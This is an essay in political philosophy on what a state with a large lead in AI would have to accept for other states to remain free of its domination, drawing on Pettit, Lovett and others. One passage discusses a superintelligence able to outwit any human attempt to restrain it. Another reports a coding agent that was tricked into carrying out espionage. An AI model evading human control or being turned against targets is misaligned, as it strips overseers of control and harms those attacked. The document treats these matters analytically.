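# Conditions under which a superior AI power would not dominate other states

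## What domination between states means

In the republican tradition of political thought, someone is dominated when another has the power to interfere in their choices and they have no control over that power, even if that power is never used. The tradition goes back to Rome, where the law divided people into the free and those with a master. In the last decades of the twentieth century, the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived it as a rival to the liberal idea that freedom means being left alone. Most of the work that followed dealt with citizens and their own governments. Theorists later turned to whether one state can dominate another.

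That question now applies to artificial intelligence. A few firms in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems, and the governments of those two countries can restrict who else uses them. If one country or bloc drew far ahead of the rest, what would it have to accept for the others to count as free in relation to it?

### The kind master

The usual starting point is a slave whose kind master never beats him, gives him light work and leaves his evenings alone. Republicans argue that he is still not free, because his master could sell him tomorrow and, knowing this, he has every reason to keep the master in a good mood. Isaiah Berlin's account of liberty as the absence of interference implies that the slave is already fairly free and becomes freer if his master gets lazier, which republicans find absurd.

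In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Philip Pettit counts freedom among the goods that have to hold robustly. You are free only if nobody interferes with you now and nobody would have interfered had you wanted something else or had the people around you turned hostile. A master's good character cannot ensure that. Frank Lovett, the other theorist whose definitions matter most here, denies that self-regulation by the powerful can even reduce domination, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018). At his strictest, Pettit accepts an inner barrier to interference only if it disables the powerful party as a deep neurosis would.

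For Pettit, interference is intentional and takes three forms. An agent can remove one of another agent's options, attach a penalty to it, or misrepresent it through deceit, manipulation or bluff. In his example between states, the threat of sanctions replaces a country's option of annexing a territory with the option of annexing it and paying the economic cost.

So domination can exist without interference, as with the kind master, and interference does not always involve domination. Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore (*Domination and Global Political Justice*, 2015) give the example of law in a democracy, which restricts what citizens may do but is made under their control.

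Not everybody accepts that unused power dominates. In one objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Katz, Columbus sails along the edge of the Americas and never lands. Europeans would have had the power to destroy the societies on shore without using it, and it sounds odd to call that a history of European domination. The objection has some force as a point about how we use the word, but it is weaker when the powerful party has already acted against somebody. Thomas Wartenberg's work suggests why. An employee who has seen the boss fire other people at will does as she is told, even though nobody has ever threatened her. Between states, cases like hers are much more common than cases like the one with Columbus.

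### Alien control

In his 2010 article "A Republican Law of Peoples", Pettit explains how one state dominates another through what he calls alien control. One party controls what another does when its wishes affect how the other is likely to choose. This control is alien when it takes the choice away from the other party, which can happen in three ways.

A much stronger state can dominate a weaker one in three ways, for example when the weaker state is considering a tax on foreign technology firms and the stronger state, home to those firms, opposes it. The stronger state may interfere by cutting off the supply of AI services or letting it be known that it will. It may instead invigilate, Pettit's word for watching another's choices and standing ready to interfere only if they displease. If the weaker state's parliament then rejects the tax for domestic reasons, the stronger state doesn't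 have to act and nobody suffers a visible loss, yet the parliament would have been punished for passing the tax. The third way is intimidation, in which ministers in the weaker state guess how the stronger one would respond and never bring the tax to cabinet. This can happen even when the stronger state is paying no attention.

Invigilation and intimidation leave almost no trace. They can stop a state from even drafting a bill, and undrafted bills are harder to count than complaints or sanctions. A strong state's record of good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that other states are free from its domination.

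In a later version of the theory, which Buckinx and colleagues summarise, Pettit distinguishes active, virtual and reserve control. Reserve control is roughly the power of someone who has no view about your choice now but could form one and enforce it. A small country whose affairs interest no one in Washington or Beijing this year is subject to reserve control.

Pettit treats two kinds of influence as harmless, since otherwise every conversation between unequal states would count against the stronger one. The first is influence through reasons that the other side can take or leave. The stronger state's diplomats may argue that the tax will drive away investment, provided the weaker state suffers no penalty for ignoring them. The second is checked control, which Pettit illustrates with Ulysses, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast before the ship passes the Sirens and to ignore him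 when he begs for release. The sailors frustrate what he wants at that moment, and he is physically at their mercy, but they hold him on his own instructions and the arrangement ends when he said it would.

A treaty can work like Ulysses' order that his sailors tie him to the mast. A state that agrees to inspections and to penalties for breach has authorised the interference that follows, and Pettit distinguishes such constraints, which a state opts into, from those that outside powers impose. Much depends on whether the sailors would in fact untie him. If they could leave him tied and sail to a port of their choosing, they would follow his order only for as long as they wished. Most of the candidate conditions for a non-dominating AI power are meant to put a strong state in the sailors' position, and the recurring doubt is whether anything holds it there. Where nothing does, calling the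 arrangement a "guarantee" only relabels it, because it still lasts only as long as the stronger side wishes.

### Why states, and which states

Pettit argues that dominating a state is bad because of the harm to its people, and he sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such. On his account, a state is an agent of a kind, since it pursues goals, speaks, makes pledges and exposes itself to complaint when it breaks them. A people is the body of individuals whom a state governs and in whose name it claims to speak. Where citizens control their state, its actions are theirs. But if an outside power can remove or penalise the state's options, the citizens' control is incomplete, because some of what the state does to them reflects a foreign will.

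Pettit holds that a free people has sovereign liberties, choices that all peoples could enjoy together, just as a free person has basic liberties that everyone can exercise at once. Sovereign liberties exclude military, economic or diplomatic interference with other peoples, except perhaps in retaliation, and one-sided use of shared resources such as fish stocks. An international order has to define these liberties, which Pettit expects to take a long time. Nobody has settled whether they include access to another country's best AI models, or whether withholding the models is simply a choice about one's own goods. Pettit's text supports protecting, and "perhaps" resourcing, peoples in the exercise of their liberties, which leaves the question open.

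Under Pettit's eyeball test, a person has enough protection if she can look others in the eye without reason for the fear or deference that their power over her might inspire. For states he proposes the straight-talk test. Representatives of different countries should be able to deal frankly with one another, with nobody driven to the "mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant" and nobody entitled to talk like a master. Hard bargaining is allowed. Pettit concedes that this test is less vivid than the original. It is also harder to apply, since diplomats flatter for all sorts of reasons, but one can observe what ministers of weaker states are willing to say in public about a stronger one.

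Pettit confines his concern to representative states, meaning effective states under popular control. Buckinx and colleagues report that his republican order has no reason to protect the interests of other states. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, objects that dominating any state, representative or not, means dominating its people at least in their basic power to constitute themselves politically, and that gains in individual freedom cannot justify it. Her objection seems right for present purposes. If a foreign AI power can coerce an autocracy, the autocracy's citizens are subject to two powers they do not control. If only representative states counted, a superior power could also satisfy every condition by being considerate to democracies. The weaker states in question are therefore all those behind the leading AI power, whether rich or poor, ally or rival.

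### Two accounts of arbitrary power

Republicans object to power that is arbitrary, and Lovett and Pettit give the word different meanings.

In his earlier work, Lovett calls power arbitrary when it is not "reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures, or goals" that are common knowledge to everyone concerned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view proceduralism. On this view, it does not matter who wrote the rules. Lovett imagines a society where one group has all the power and uses it without restraint. The weaker groups cannot overturn this, so they ask only that the privileges of the powerful be written down and enforced impartially by independent judges. The powerful agree, since the rules favour them anyway. Lovett holds that domination has then decreased. He accepted the uncomfortable implication that even apartheid might in principle cease to be domination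 if it kept strictly to explicit rules, though he thought it would remain oppressive for other reasons.

For Pettit, power is arbitrary when those subject to it do not control it. According to the 2016 paper, one party holds such power over another's choice to the extent that it can intentionally interfere in that choice without the other's "permission or control". Power can therefore be predictable and still arbitrary. A benevolent colonial government could run an orderly legal system, but its power would be arbitrary if its subjects did not control it.

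An example shows where Lovett's and Pettit's accounts differ. Suppose a country leading in AI publishes an export rule that sorts foreign states into groups by listed criteria and gives each group a yearly ceiling on advanced chips. Courts strike down any decision that departs from the rule, and it can change only by a slow, public procedure. Foreign governments know all this but have no say in any of it. On Lovett's account, a state in the middle group is not dominated through this rule, because officials in the leading country cannot tighten the ceiling when the state annoys them. On Pettit's account, it is dominated, because the ceiling reflects the leading country's will and the weaker state cannot change it.

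Pettit's own straight-talk test gives Lovett's view some support, because under such a rule the weaker state's ministers can speak bluntly without losing chips. But they still have strong reason to ingratiate themselves with the stronger state when the rule is due for revision. The philosopher Christopher McCammon's work also raises a problem about groups. Rules that bind each member of a powerful group may strengthen the group as a whole if only its members help write them. The segregation laws of the American South worked this way, and an export regime drafted on only one side of the border has the same structure, whatever its purposes.

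The example resembles a real rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026) describes its three tiers, which gave eighteen close allies preferential access, placed near-total restrictions on countries under an arms embargo, and capped imports of computing power for everybody else. Allies in the capped tier complained. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. A rule that a state can drop within four months of issuing it arguably fails Lovett's test as well, since it constrains the state only until the state changes its mind. The American order of June 2026 that led the AI developer Anthropic to switch off its most advanced models worldwide came without published criteria and would fail on either account.

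Migration offers a parallel. Honohan (2014) argues in *Domination and migration* that both the general right of states to control entry and the wide discretion in their procedures leave outsiders vulnerable to arbitrary power. Lovett's account would condemn the discretion, but objecting to the general right requires an account like Pettit's. States are very unlikely to give up their say over either borders or exports, so Lovett's standard, which does not require this, is easier to meet. A condition may therefore meet Lovett's standard and still fail Pettit's.

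### Lovett's three elements

*A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (Lovett, 2010) treats people or groups as dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. On this account, domination combines dependence, an imbalance of power, and arbitrariness in how the stronger side can use its power.

Lovett measures dependence by how much a person would lose by leaving the relationship. Someone who can easily find an equally good job hardly depends on her employer, and he probably cannot dominate her, even if he is bad-tempered. Imbalance means that one side has more power over the other than the other has over it. Domination comes in degrees because the definition uses the phrase "to the extent that", and changing any one element may reduce it. A weaker state could find another supplier, build up its own power, or get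 the stronger side to accept rules.

Lovett has since dropped the requirement of unequal power, persuaded by Andreas Schmidt's case of two perfectly matched gunslingers in a lawless territory, each able to kill the other at will. Neither controls the other's power, so if domination is defined in terms of uncontrolled interference, each dominates the other. MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* sets out one reply, that each gunslinger's power checks the other's through the threat of retaliation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacRae himself thinks the gunslingers depend on each other's arbitrary will but do not dominate each other, because domination has always been a complaint about unequal status.

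If Schmidt is right, a weaker state would not become free by catching up. Two countries that could each wreck the other's power grid with AI-assisted attacks would both be unfree, and a world of several equal AI powers might contain more domination than a world with one. If MacRae is right, parity would end the domination, though the two countries would still be a danger to each other. The dispute matters little when one power has a very large lead, because the states are then unequal by definition.

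### What makes an AI power superior

A superior AI power is a state or bloc so far ahead in AI that others can neither catch up soon nor easily do without its AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it and the developer cannot switch it off on other people's machines.

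The most extreme lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that its holder could achieve military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning of those who expect AI to produce such an advantage. In their view, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, human expertise will stop limiting the pace of progress, and even a small lead will widen. They expect the leader to develop missile interception good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, cyber attacks that disable an opponent's means of retaliation, and swarms of autonomous drones. It could then neutralise its opponents' forces with little damage to itself, or threaten to, and so permanently shut down every rival AI programme.

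Many people doubt this. Amadori and colleagues describe one camp that expects AI to replace much human work without giving any state the military means to prevail over all others. Another expects humans to lose control of such powerful systems, in which case no state would hold the advantage. Each step in the argument is a forecast, and the paper surveys expert opinion without testing those forecasts. Still, it matters that people who take the prospect seriously also have a plan for it. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* proposed that once the United States was clearly winning, it should offer its adversaries guaranteed non-interference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of AI if they accepted limits on their own programmes. This is a kind master's offer, and it might be a good one to accept, but on Pettit's account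 it would not make the states that accepted it any freer unless something besides American goodwill stood behind the guarantee.

A state is a superior AI power if others lag it by years and would lose a great deal by going without its AI, which is much less than a decisive strategic advantage. A state can be superior to some countries and not to others, and this fits the situation in 2026 rather well. Woodward and Rogoyski estimated in August that the United States and China account for about ninety per cent of the compute for developing and running frontier systems. The cost of training at the frontier has grown two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year, which puts it out of reach for nearly everyone else. Observers generally still rank the United States first, but China has narrowed the gap considerably over the past year. Neither is plainly superior to the other in this sense, but both come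 close to being superior to most other states.

A country that relies on open-weight models has useful AI that nobody can take back, but it is less capable than the leading models. Most of the prominent open-weight models are now Chinese. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes assessed one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. It completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5 with their safeguards switched off for the test.

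Pettit and Lovett both hold that only agents can dominate, which excludes market forces and the general drift of technology. Governments are agents, and so are multinational companies, which Pettit lists among the bodies that can dominate a people. Blocs are less clear, because any collection of states could in theory act together against a victim, and if that were enough, everyone would always be dominated. Lovett addresses this with the idea of a latent team, a group that has already solved the problem of acting together or is about to. Allies that habitually enforce a joint export-control list would be a latent team, but a set of countries that merely have good AI laboratories would not.

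### Exposure and dependence

A superior AI power can threaten a weaker state in two ways, and they call for different remedies. Exposure is being open to interference that one cannot prevent, such as a cyber attack or military coercion. Dependence is being unable to do without what the other supplies, except at high cost. (Lovett's "dependence" is wider and takes in both, since a country can no more leave the range of its neighbour's missiles than a serf can leave the estate.)

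A state can be exposed to another state's use of AI without trading with it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators tricked the company's coding agent into working for them and had it do an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work against some thirty organisations. An organisation targeted this way gains no protection by cancelling its own subscriptions to AI services. But only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and attackers in such campaigns mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, like missing software updates and default passwords, so the exposure that AI adds today is real but not overwhelming.

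Dependence gives the supplier's government power because it can cut off the supply. A state whose hospitals, banks and ministries run on a foreign model has something to lose whenever that government is displeased, even if it would never attack. Dependence and vulnerability to attack also reinforce each other. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a country cut off from frontier models loses tools for defending its networks while its adversaries go on using comparable tools to attack them. A state that feels exposed also has a strong motive to buy protection from the superior power, which makes it more dependent.

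Six conditions might stop a superior AI power from dominating other states, and most of them address one of the two problems, exposure and dependence, much better than the other. Enforceable limits on what the power may do with its AI, such as a ban on certain cyber operations, reduce exposure but do not help a country that fears losing its supply. Access that the supplier cannot withdraw at will reduces dependence, as does credible exit, meaning alternatives good enough to make a cut-off bearable. A country with both could still have its power grid attacked by the state that used to sell it AI. Rights to contest decisions can help with either problem, depending on which decisions they cover. A country could appeal against the loss of a licence, but there is no obvious court in which to appeal against a covert operation it has not discovered. Transparency helps a country discover such operations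 and helps with policing limits in general, but a country can know exactly what a stronger state can do to it and still be unable to stop it. Shared control of the leading systems would address both problems at their source, because weaker states would help decide what the systems do and who gets to use them, but it also requires the most from the state that is ahead.

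## Whether a power can be superior without dominating

There is an argument that no condition could stop a superior AI power from dominating weaker states. It has three premises:

1. Whoever has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in another's choices dominates that other, whether or not they use it.
2. A superior AI power has the capacity to interfere in the choices of weaker states.
3. Nothing the superior power accepts can put that capacity under anyone else's control, because a power so far ahead could always break its word.

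If all this is true, a superior AI power dominates other states simply by being superior, and the only remedy is for it to lose its lead. Treaties and guaranteed access would make weaker states more comfortable but no freer. Republican theorists must hold that unused power dominates, but the claims about what an AI lead allows a state to do, and whether anything could check it, are empirical and less secure than they look.

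### The Gentle Giant

The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who could overpower anybody but lives as a recluse. As Simpson (2017) reports in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Kramer grants that the giant dominates the people around him but denies that this makes them any less free. Kramer and Ian Carter, another defender of the liberal view, hold that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is. They think liberals can account for everything valuable in republican freedom, including the assurance it gives, by calculating how much interference a person should expect over time. On this view, a superior AI power with a peaceful record and stable institutions would leave its neighbours almost as free as if it did not exist.

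Pettit replies that if freedom were only a matter of a low probability of interference, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master, who would then be less likely to interfere. Pettit thinks this is absurd, because the need to flatter is a large part of what is wrong with being a slave. Similarly, a government that drops its objections to a stronger state's policies and votes with it at the United Nations has probably reduced its risk of losing access to that state's AI, and on the probability view this makes it freer.

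Quentin Skinner gives a related answer in his work on the seventeenth-century English republicans. People who know that they live at someone else's discretion begin to censor themselves, so their dependence constrains them before anyone has acted.

Kramer and Carter can accept much of this. A slave who has to flatter cannot both speak his mind and go unpunished, so the probability view already counts him as unfree to do the two together. The remaining disagreement is over cases like the giant's, where flattery would be pointless because he will never interfere.

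Republicans do care about probability, as Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. They want protection to be as reliable as possible in every scenario, including those where the stronger party has turned hostile, however unlikely. In notation that is mine rather than theirs, let W be the event that the stronger state wants to interfere, and I the event that it succeeds. P(I) = P(W) × P(I | W) matters on the probability view, while republicans care about P(I | W).

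Suppose a friendly state has a one per cent chance of turning hostile this year, and nothing could stop it if it did. An unfriendly state has a fifty per cent chance of turning hostile, but its neighbours' defences would defeat forty-nine out of fifty attempts to interfere with them. Both states have a one per cent chance of interfering successfully, so on the probability view their neighbours are equally free. On Lovett and Pettit's view, the unfriendly state's neighbours are much better protected, because the friendly state's neighbours have only its permission to rely on.

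This disagreement matters less for states than for Kramer's giant, because the giant has a settled temperament and states change their leaders every few years. A state with a one per cent chance of turning hostile each year has about an eighteen per cent chance of doing so within twenty years, and a country deciding whose AI should run its hospitals has to plan that far ahead. So even on Kramer and Carter's account, a weaker state has reason to want protection that doesn't depend on who wins the stronger state's next election.

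The odds are also hard to estimate when the relevant capabilities are secret. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) asks whether people who live in fear of rogue police officers are unfree because they believe they are, and answers with a qualified yes. She argues that, in some circumstances, a judgement about someone's freedom can depend on which beliefs about the risk are warranted. If that carries over to states, a weaker state's well-founded suspicions can bear on whether it is free, even if the stronger state has no hostile plans.

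### Why a coalition differs from a state

Simpson's own objection is more radical, because he thinks republican freedom is impossible for anyone. He starts from Pettit's view that only an external check on the powerful can free the people under them, and tests it on a case with three masters and one slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can together. If one master is ready to attack and the other two are kind, the slave is clearly at the mercy of the kind ones, since the attack would go ahead if either changed her mind. If all three are kind, two would have to change their minds, but the slave still has only their goodwill to protect him and still has reason to seek their favor.

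Simpson's real-world parallel is a Dalit man in rural India who draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. Within living memory, Dalits were lynched for this. In Simpson's example, the villagers have since become convinced of everyone's equal dignity, and the man draws his water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' convictions, an internal check, protect him. Simpson argues that everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position, since others could always band together against them. He concludes that nobody has republican freedom, not even kings and generals.

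This creates a dilemma for Pettit, who relies on the people to keep the state in check, in the extreme case by revolution. No citizen can do that alone, so the people must hold this power jointly. But people who can jointly bring down a government can also jointly overpower any one citizen. Pettit must either deny that such joint powers exist, which leaves nothing to stop the state from dominating everyone, or accept them and with them the conclusion that the people dominate everyone.

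Lovett and Pettit reply that a group's potential to act together is not yet an ability. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two residents would together be strong enough to overpower her, but two random residents who both wanted to would be unable to, because neither would know what the other wanted, and asking a neighbour to join an assault is risky.

To dominate a person, a group would have to be what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team. If its members came to share a hostile wish, they would all know that they shared it, and they would have a way to act on it or at least to get together and plan. The white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century could be such a team, since each knew that the others would help throw out a black customer. Citizens of a healthy democracy are a capable team against a government that breaks the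 constitution, but not against a random neighbour, because the norms that rally them against the government would also turn them against anyone who proposed ganging up on the neighbour.

Simpson replied in *Freedom and Trust* (2019). His original article concluded that nobody can be free without relying on other people's civic virtue, and that republicans should therefore give up the demand for external checks in every case. The wider dispute is still open. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, lists several other writers who argue that republican freedom is impossible, and he finds the republican standard of protection too vague for a definitive verdict.

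Most of this dispute does not apply when the "coalition" is a single state with a technological lead. A state is already an agent with a chain of command, so it can act without many separate people happening to agree. Simpson discusses a test for power that he takes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. An agent has the power to interfere if the interference would happen once that agent decided on it, with everyone else's will unchanged. A superior AI power can pass this test on its own, so the reply that citizens do not dominate one another does not extend to its relations with weaker states.

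If Simpson is right, a superior AI power dominates weaker states, but so does every group of countries that could gang up on them, so the complaint against the AI power is much weaker. His remedy, the virtue of people who live together, is hard to apply across borders, because a weaker state would have to trust the character of a foreign government. Simpson also says that the Gentle Giant doesn't make republican freedom impossible, since no such giants exist, and if they did, the state might protect people from them. But a superior AI power could be a real giant, and no world state exists to protect others from it.

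Lovett and Pettit's reply suggests how weaker states might protect themselves. One of their examples of a team is a consumer boycott, in which people coordinate for a single purpose without forming a permanent organisation. If weaker states all knew that an attack on one would bring an agreed response from the rest, they would be a capable team, and the superior power would face an external check.

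Republicans also disagree about how lasting a power must be to dominate. Lovett and Pettit say that an armed mugger dominates you while he has you alone in a park at night. Gädeke (2019) argues that domination has a structural dimension and should be kept separate from opportunistic power like the mugger's. A country that discovers a flaw in everyone's banking software a few weeks before anybody else has the mugger's kind of power. A country whose chips, data centres and models run other countries' public services has power more like that of a husband under nineteenth-century marriage law. His power came both from the law and from employers who would not hire women, which made it hard for a wife to do without him. A superior AI power has a lasting lead, so it would usually dominate on Gädeke's account as well.

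### Kolodny's objection

Kolodny doubts that freedom is the main thing at stake between the master and the slave. He thinks people object instead to being inferior to someone else in a hierarchy, which he calls subordination. Pettit (2026) compares the two complaints in *Domination and Subordination*, a paper for a New York University colloquium. One person can be subordinate to another because the other can interfere with them, has more influence over third parties, or enjoys more regard for no good reason.

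Subordination also requires that the stronger party use its power or endorse the inequality, or that the weaker party submit out of fear or gratitude. Kolodny thinks it holds only between individual human beings, because ranking a person below a collective body would be a category mistake.

Pettit points out that on this account a stronger party could presumably end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse its power. The Gentle Giant and a superior AI power that behaved modestly would then not be at fault. If subordination holds only between human beings, states can't subordinate one another, although a minister might still have to grovel to a foreign official.

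Kolodny thinks inferiority is the more obvious wrong, but he accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable too. That is enough to cover weaker states, which worry that the superior power might attack them or cut them off, however politely it treats them. Kolodny's theory may also miss an objectionable kind of power asymmetry. According to his *Replies* to his critics, Elena Icardi argues that Gädeke's notion of "systemic domination" can identify it.

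Kolodny's doubts about control are harder to answer. Republican theorists hold that citizens control their state if they have an equal share of influence over it. Kolodny objects that an equal but tiny share in a collective decision gives an individual no control over the result, and Simpson agrees. A country with one vote out of fifty on an international AI council would have the same problem.

### Being ahead and having power over others

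Whether a superior AI power can interfere in other states' choices depends on what it is good at and how much they rely on it. For example, a country might have AI that designs proteins no one else will be able to design for years. It would have better medicines and richer companies than its neighbours, who might well envy it. But if they could manage without its products, its lead would give it no way to interfere in their choices.

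A country's lead in designing drugs would become a threat to its neighbours if their hospitals came to depend on a drug that only that country could make, because its government could then threaten to stop the supply. It would also become a threat if the country used the same skills to design pathogens. Leads in some other fields are threatening from the start, because AI that finds flaws in software or writes convincing disinformation can be used directly against other states, whether or not they buy anything from its owner.

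Pettit adds that a dominating agent must know about its power. Someone who doesn't realise they have the means to interfere can't choose to use them. So a government doesn't yet dominate through a new model if nobody there knows what the model could do to a foreign power grid. Governments and AI companies test new models partly to find out such things, so this is not very reassuring. Pettit also cites Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power". A state that others wrongly think is far ahead may get much the same deference as one that really is.

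The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone may be dominated even if nobody has total power over them. A state can therefore dominate others without a decisive strategic advantage. But freedom doesn't require total protection either. Pettit thinks people may not need any protection from trivial penalties, and that fear of ostracism can stop the powerful from using some of their powers even where no law forbids it. Simpson is sceptical about relying on such norms, because disapproval deters only some thefts and even fewer murders. Fear of disapproval probably protects weaker states better against a cut-off that everyone can see than against a covert cyber attack.

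The claim that nothing could bring a superior power under control fits a state with a decisive strategic advantage, because such a state could by definition defeat any attempt to check it. The claim is much less convincing for a state that is only superior. A country can be years ahead in AI and still depend on imports or have cities within range of foreign missiles, and other states can use these weaknesses to punish it for breaking its word. If Schmidt is right about the gunslingers, though, a check based on mutual threats may leave both sides dominated. Whether conditions can prevent domination therefore depends largely on how far ahead the leading power is. They may also be easier to establish while its lead is moderate.

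### A friendly superintelligence and its owner

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that once computers got control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, hope to avoid disaster by making it friendly, so that it continues to care about human interests. The objection from republican political theory is that people living under a friendly superintelligence would still be unfree, as a pet is even with a kind owner, because a superintelligence that could override human choices whenever it liked would be humanity's master even if it never did so.

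An AI that interfered only for people's good would still leave them unfree, as a benevolent dictator does his subjects. A better defense of friendly AI is that it could ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions. But republicans think people must also be able to stop a government that ignores them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Much of the writing on superintelligence assumes that such a machine could outwit any human attempt to restrain it, in which case people could not overthrow it.

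The most interesting reply is that the machine might be built so that it could never want to harm people. A guarantee that it won't act against human wishes is not enough, because it could still do so if it wanted to. It is unclear whether a machine that could not want this would still be an agent, or whether anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Permanently fixing its motives would also be dangerous if its designers had misunderstood people's interests.

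This argument applies only partly to a state that owns a superintelligence. If the machine does whatever its government tells it to, other states face a human master with a very powerful tool. This obedience would protect the government from its own AI, but it wouldn't protect foreigners and might make their position worse. A government that wants to attack its neighbours usually needs many soldiers, engineers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or leak the plan, but an obedient superintelligence could do their work.

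A state, however, has voters, factions and trading partners, which the imagined superintelligence lacks, and other states may be able to use them to restrain it. The claim that nothing can restrain the master is an assumption about superintelligence, and it would apply to a state only if the state's AI had given it a decisive strategic advantage.

A state might also build its AI to refuse to attack other countries. This would restrain the state if nobody in its government could remove the refusal, but if the government could retrain the system, the refusal would be no more reliable than any other promise.

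### Keeping the power but controlling it

Smith (2013), in *A Leap into Darkness*, a dissertation on domination in international politics, describes cases that help show what control would involve. The members of a community spend every night in a fortified building whose only door opens when a man in an impenetrable office presses a red button. In one version he presses it faithfully every time. In another he makes people dance for him before he lets them out, and in a third he makes them exercise because he rightly thinks it would be good for them. Smith argues that he dominates them in all three versions.

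In the final version, the man sits in a watchtower and should open the door only when it is safe. The community can also use a teleporter to replace him after deliberation and a vote. The button works as before, but the man no longer dominates the community.

This example shows that a party can keep its power to interfere without dominating, as long as the people subject to that power control it. So the definition of domination does not require a superior AI power to give up its lead to stop dominating. But the example relies heavily on the teleporter, which lets the community remove the man whether he agrees or not. Weaker states would need something with a similar effect on a superior AI power.

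Smith is pessimistic about international politics. He considers Kant's league of peace, John Rawls's Society of Peoples, a world state, and networks of global governance bodies, and concludes that each would either leave domination in place or be impossible to reach without damaging the just relations that members of legitimate states already have.

Even if a superior AI power cannot avoid dominating weaker states, it doesn't follow that they should reject everything it offers. In his 2026 paper, Pettit writes that the domination of a choice "may always be pro tanto bad", meaning that it may always count against an arrangement but can be outweighed by other considerations. He treats domination as clearly objectionable when it affects someone's basic liberties. Smith is a little stricter and calls domination a pro tanto wrong and a serious injustice.

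On either view, a poor country could reasonably accept a vaccine designed by a superior power's AI, even if this made it dependent on that power. Some people might prefer one careful AI power to ten reckless ones if they thought the ten were likely to cause a pandemic. They could be right, but they would be trading some freedom for safety, and it would be misleading to call the result freedom.

### Three questions to ask about any condition

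Three questions help to judge whether a proposed condition would make weaker states freer:

1. Does it hold if the superior power's wishes change?
2. Can someone other than that power enforce it?
3. Can weaker states invoke it themselves?

The question about changed wishes comes from the example of the kind master. Suppose a superior power promises never to use its AI against peaceful countries, but the promise would lapse as soon as a new government disliked it. Even if the promise is sincere, it is relabelling, as is any other condition that fails this test. Relabelling can also happen in commerce. Under the American order of June 2026, Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to models they were paying for.

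Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible, since no arrangement could survive every possible change of mind. An arrangement is enough if breaking it would be so difficult or so damaging to the superior power that weaker states have no good reason to fear that power or defer to it. How much protection this takes is a matter of judgement, so Moen's complaint about vagueness has some force.

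Enforcement by others matters because the superior power might otherwise be the only judge of whether it had kept its word. But an arrangement can sometimes work without an enforcer. For example, no government can recall an open-weight model once people abroad have downloaded it. Simpson suggests in passing that machines might one day protect people without depending on anybody's will. Published weights already do something similar, though only for the models that have been published.

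Pettit's account of arbitrary power requires that weaker states be able to invoke the condition themselves, but Lovett's does not. According to Lovett and Pettit, some republicans would also accept control by allies who make common cause with the person subject to the power. If a rival great power would retaliate for an attack on a small country, the leading AI power faces an external check that would last even if its own wishes changed. The small country would be safer, but it couldn't make its protector act, and the protector might lose interest or ask for favours in return. The small country would therefore have to stay on good terms with its protector.

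## Enforceable limits on the use of AI capability

The most direct condition is an enforceable ban on certain uses of AI. A superior AI power would keep its lead, but someone else could punish it for breaking the ban. Arms-control treaties work like this, and so do the laws of war that forbid an army to shell hospitals even though it has the guns to do so.

### Which uses to limit

Weaker states have most to fear from cyber intrusion, covert influence, military coercion and the sabotage of rival AI programmes.

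Cyber intrusion means breaking into another country's networks to steal from them, disrupt them, or leave hidden access or code for later use. A total ban is unlikely because nearly every large state spies. A ban on tampering with power grids, hospitals and water systems is more realistic, since governments have already endorsed a similar voluntary norm. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure. By 2024 American agencies were accusing Chinese state-sponsored hackers of hiding in the networks of American energy, water and transport companies so that they could disrupt those networks in a conflict. China denied the accusation.

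Covert influence is harder to define. Pettit objects to deceit but not to open argument, so a ban would have to cover, for example, thousands of AI-written personas posing as local voters, but not open advocacy by embassies and foreign broadcasters.

The United Nations Charter already forbids the threat or use of force, but AI may add new means of military coercion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, sensors that reveal where nuclear submarines are, and a missile defence that removes the other side's ability to strike back. The sensors and the missile defence can weaken a country's deterrent without an attack, since a country loses much of its deterrent once it can no longer hide its submarines or strike back. A limit on using such capabilities would come too late, so a ban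 would have to cover building them.

Sabotage of rival programmes needs a limit because it could make superiority permanent. If the leading power can secretly corrupt the training data of any state that starts to catch up, weaker states lose their best hope of ending that superiority. But Hendrycks and colleagues see the same kind of sabotage as the main thing that could restrain an AI leader.

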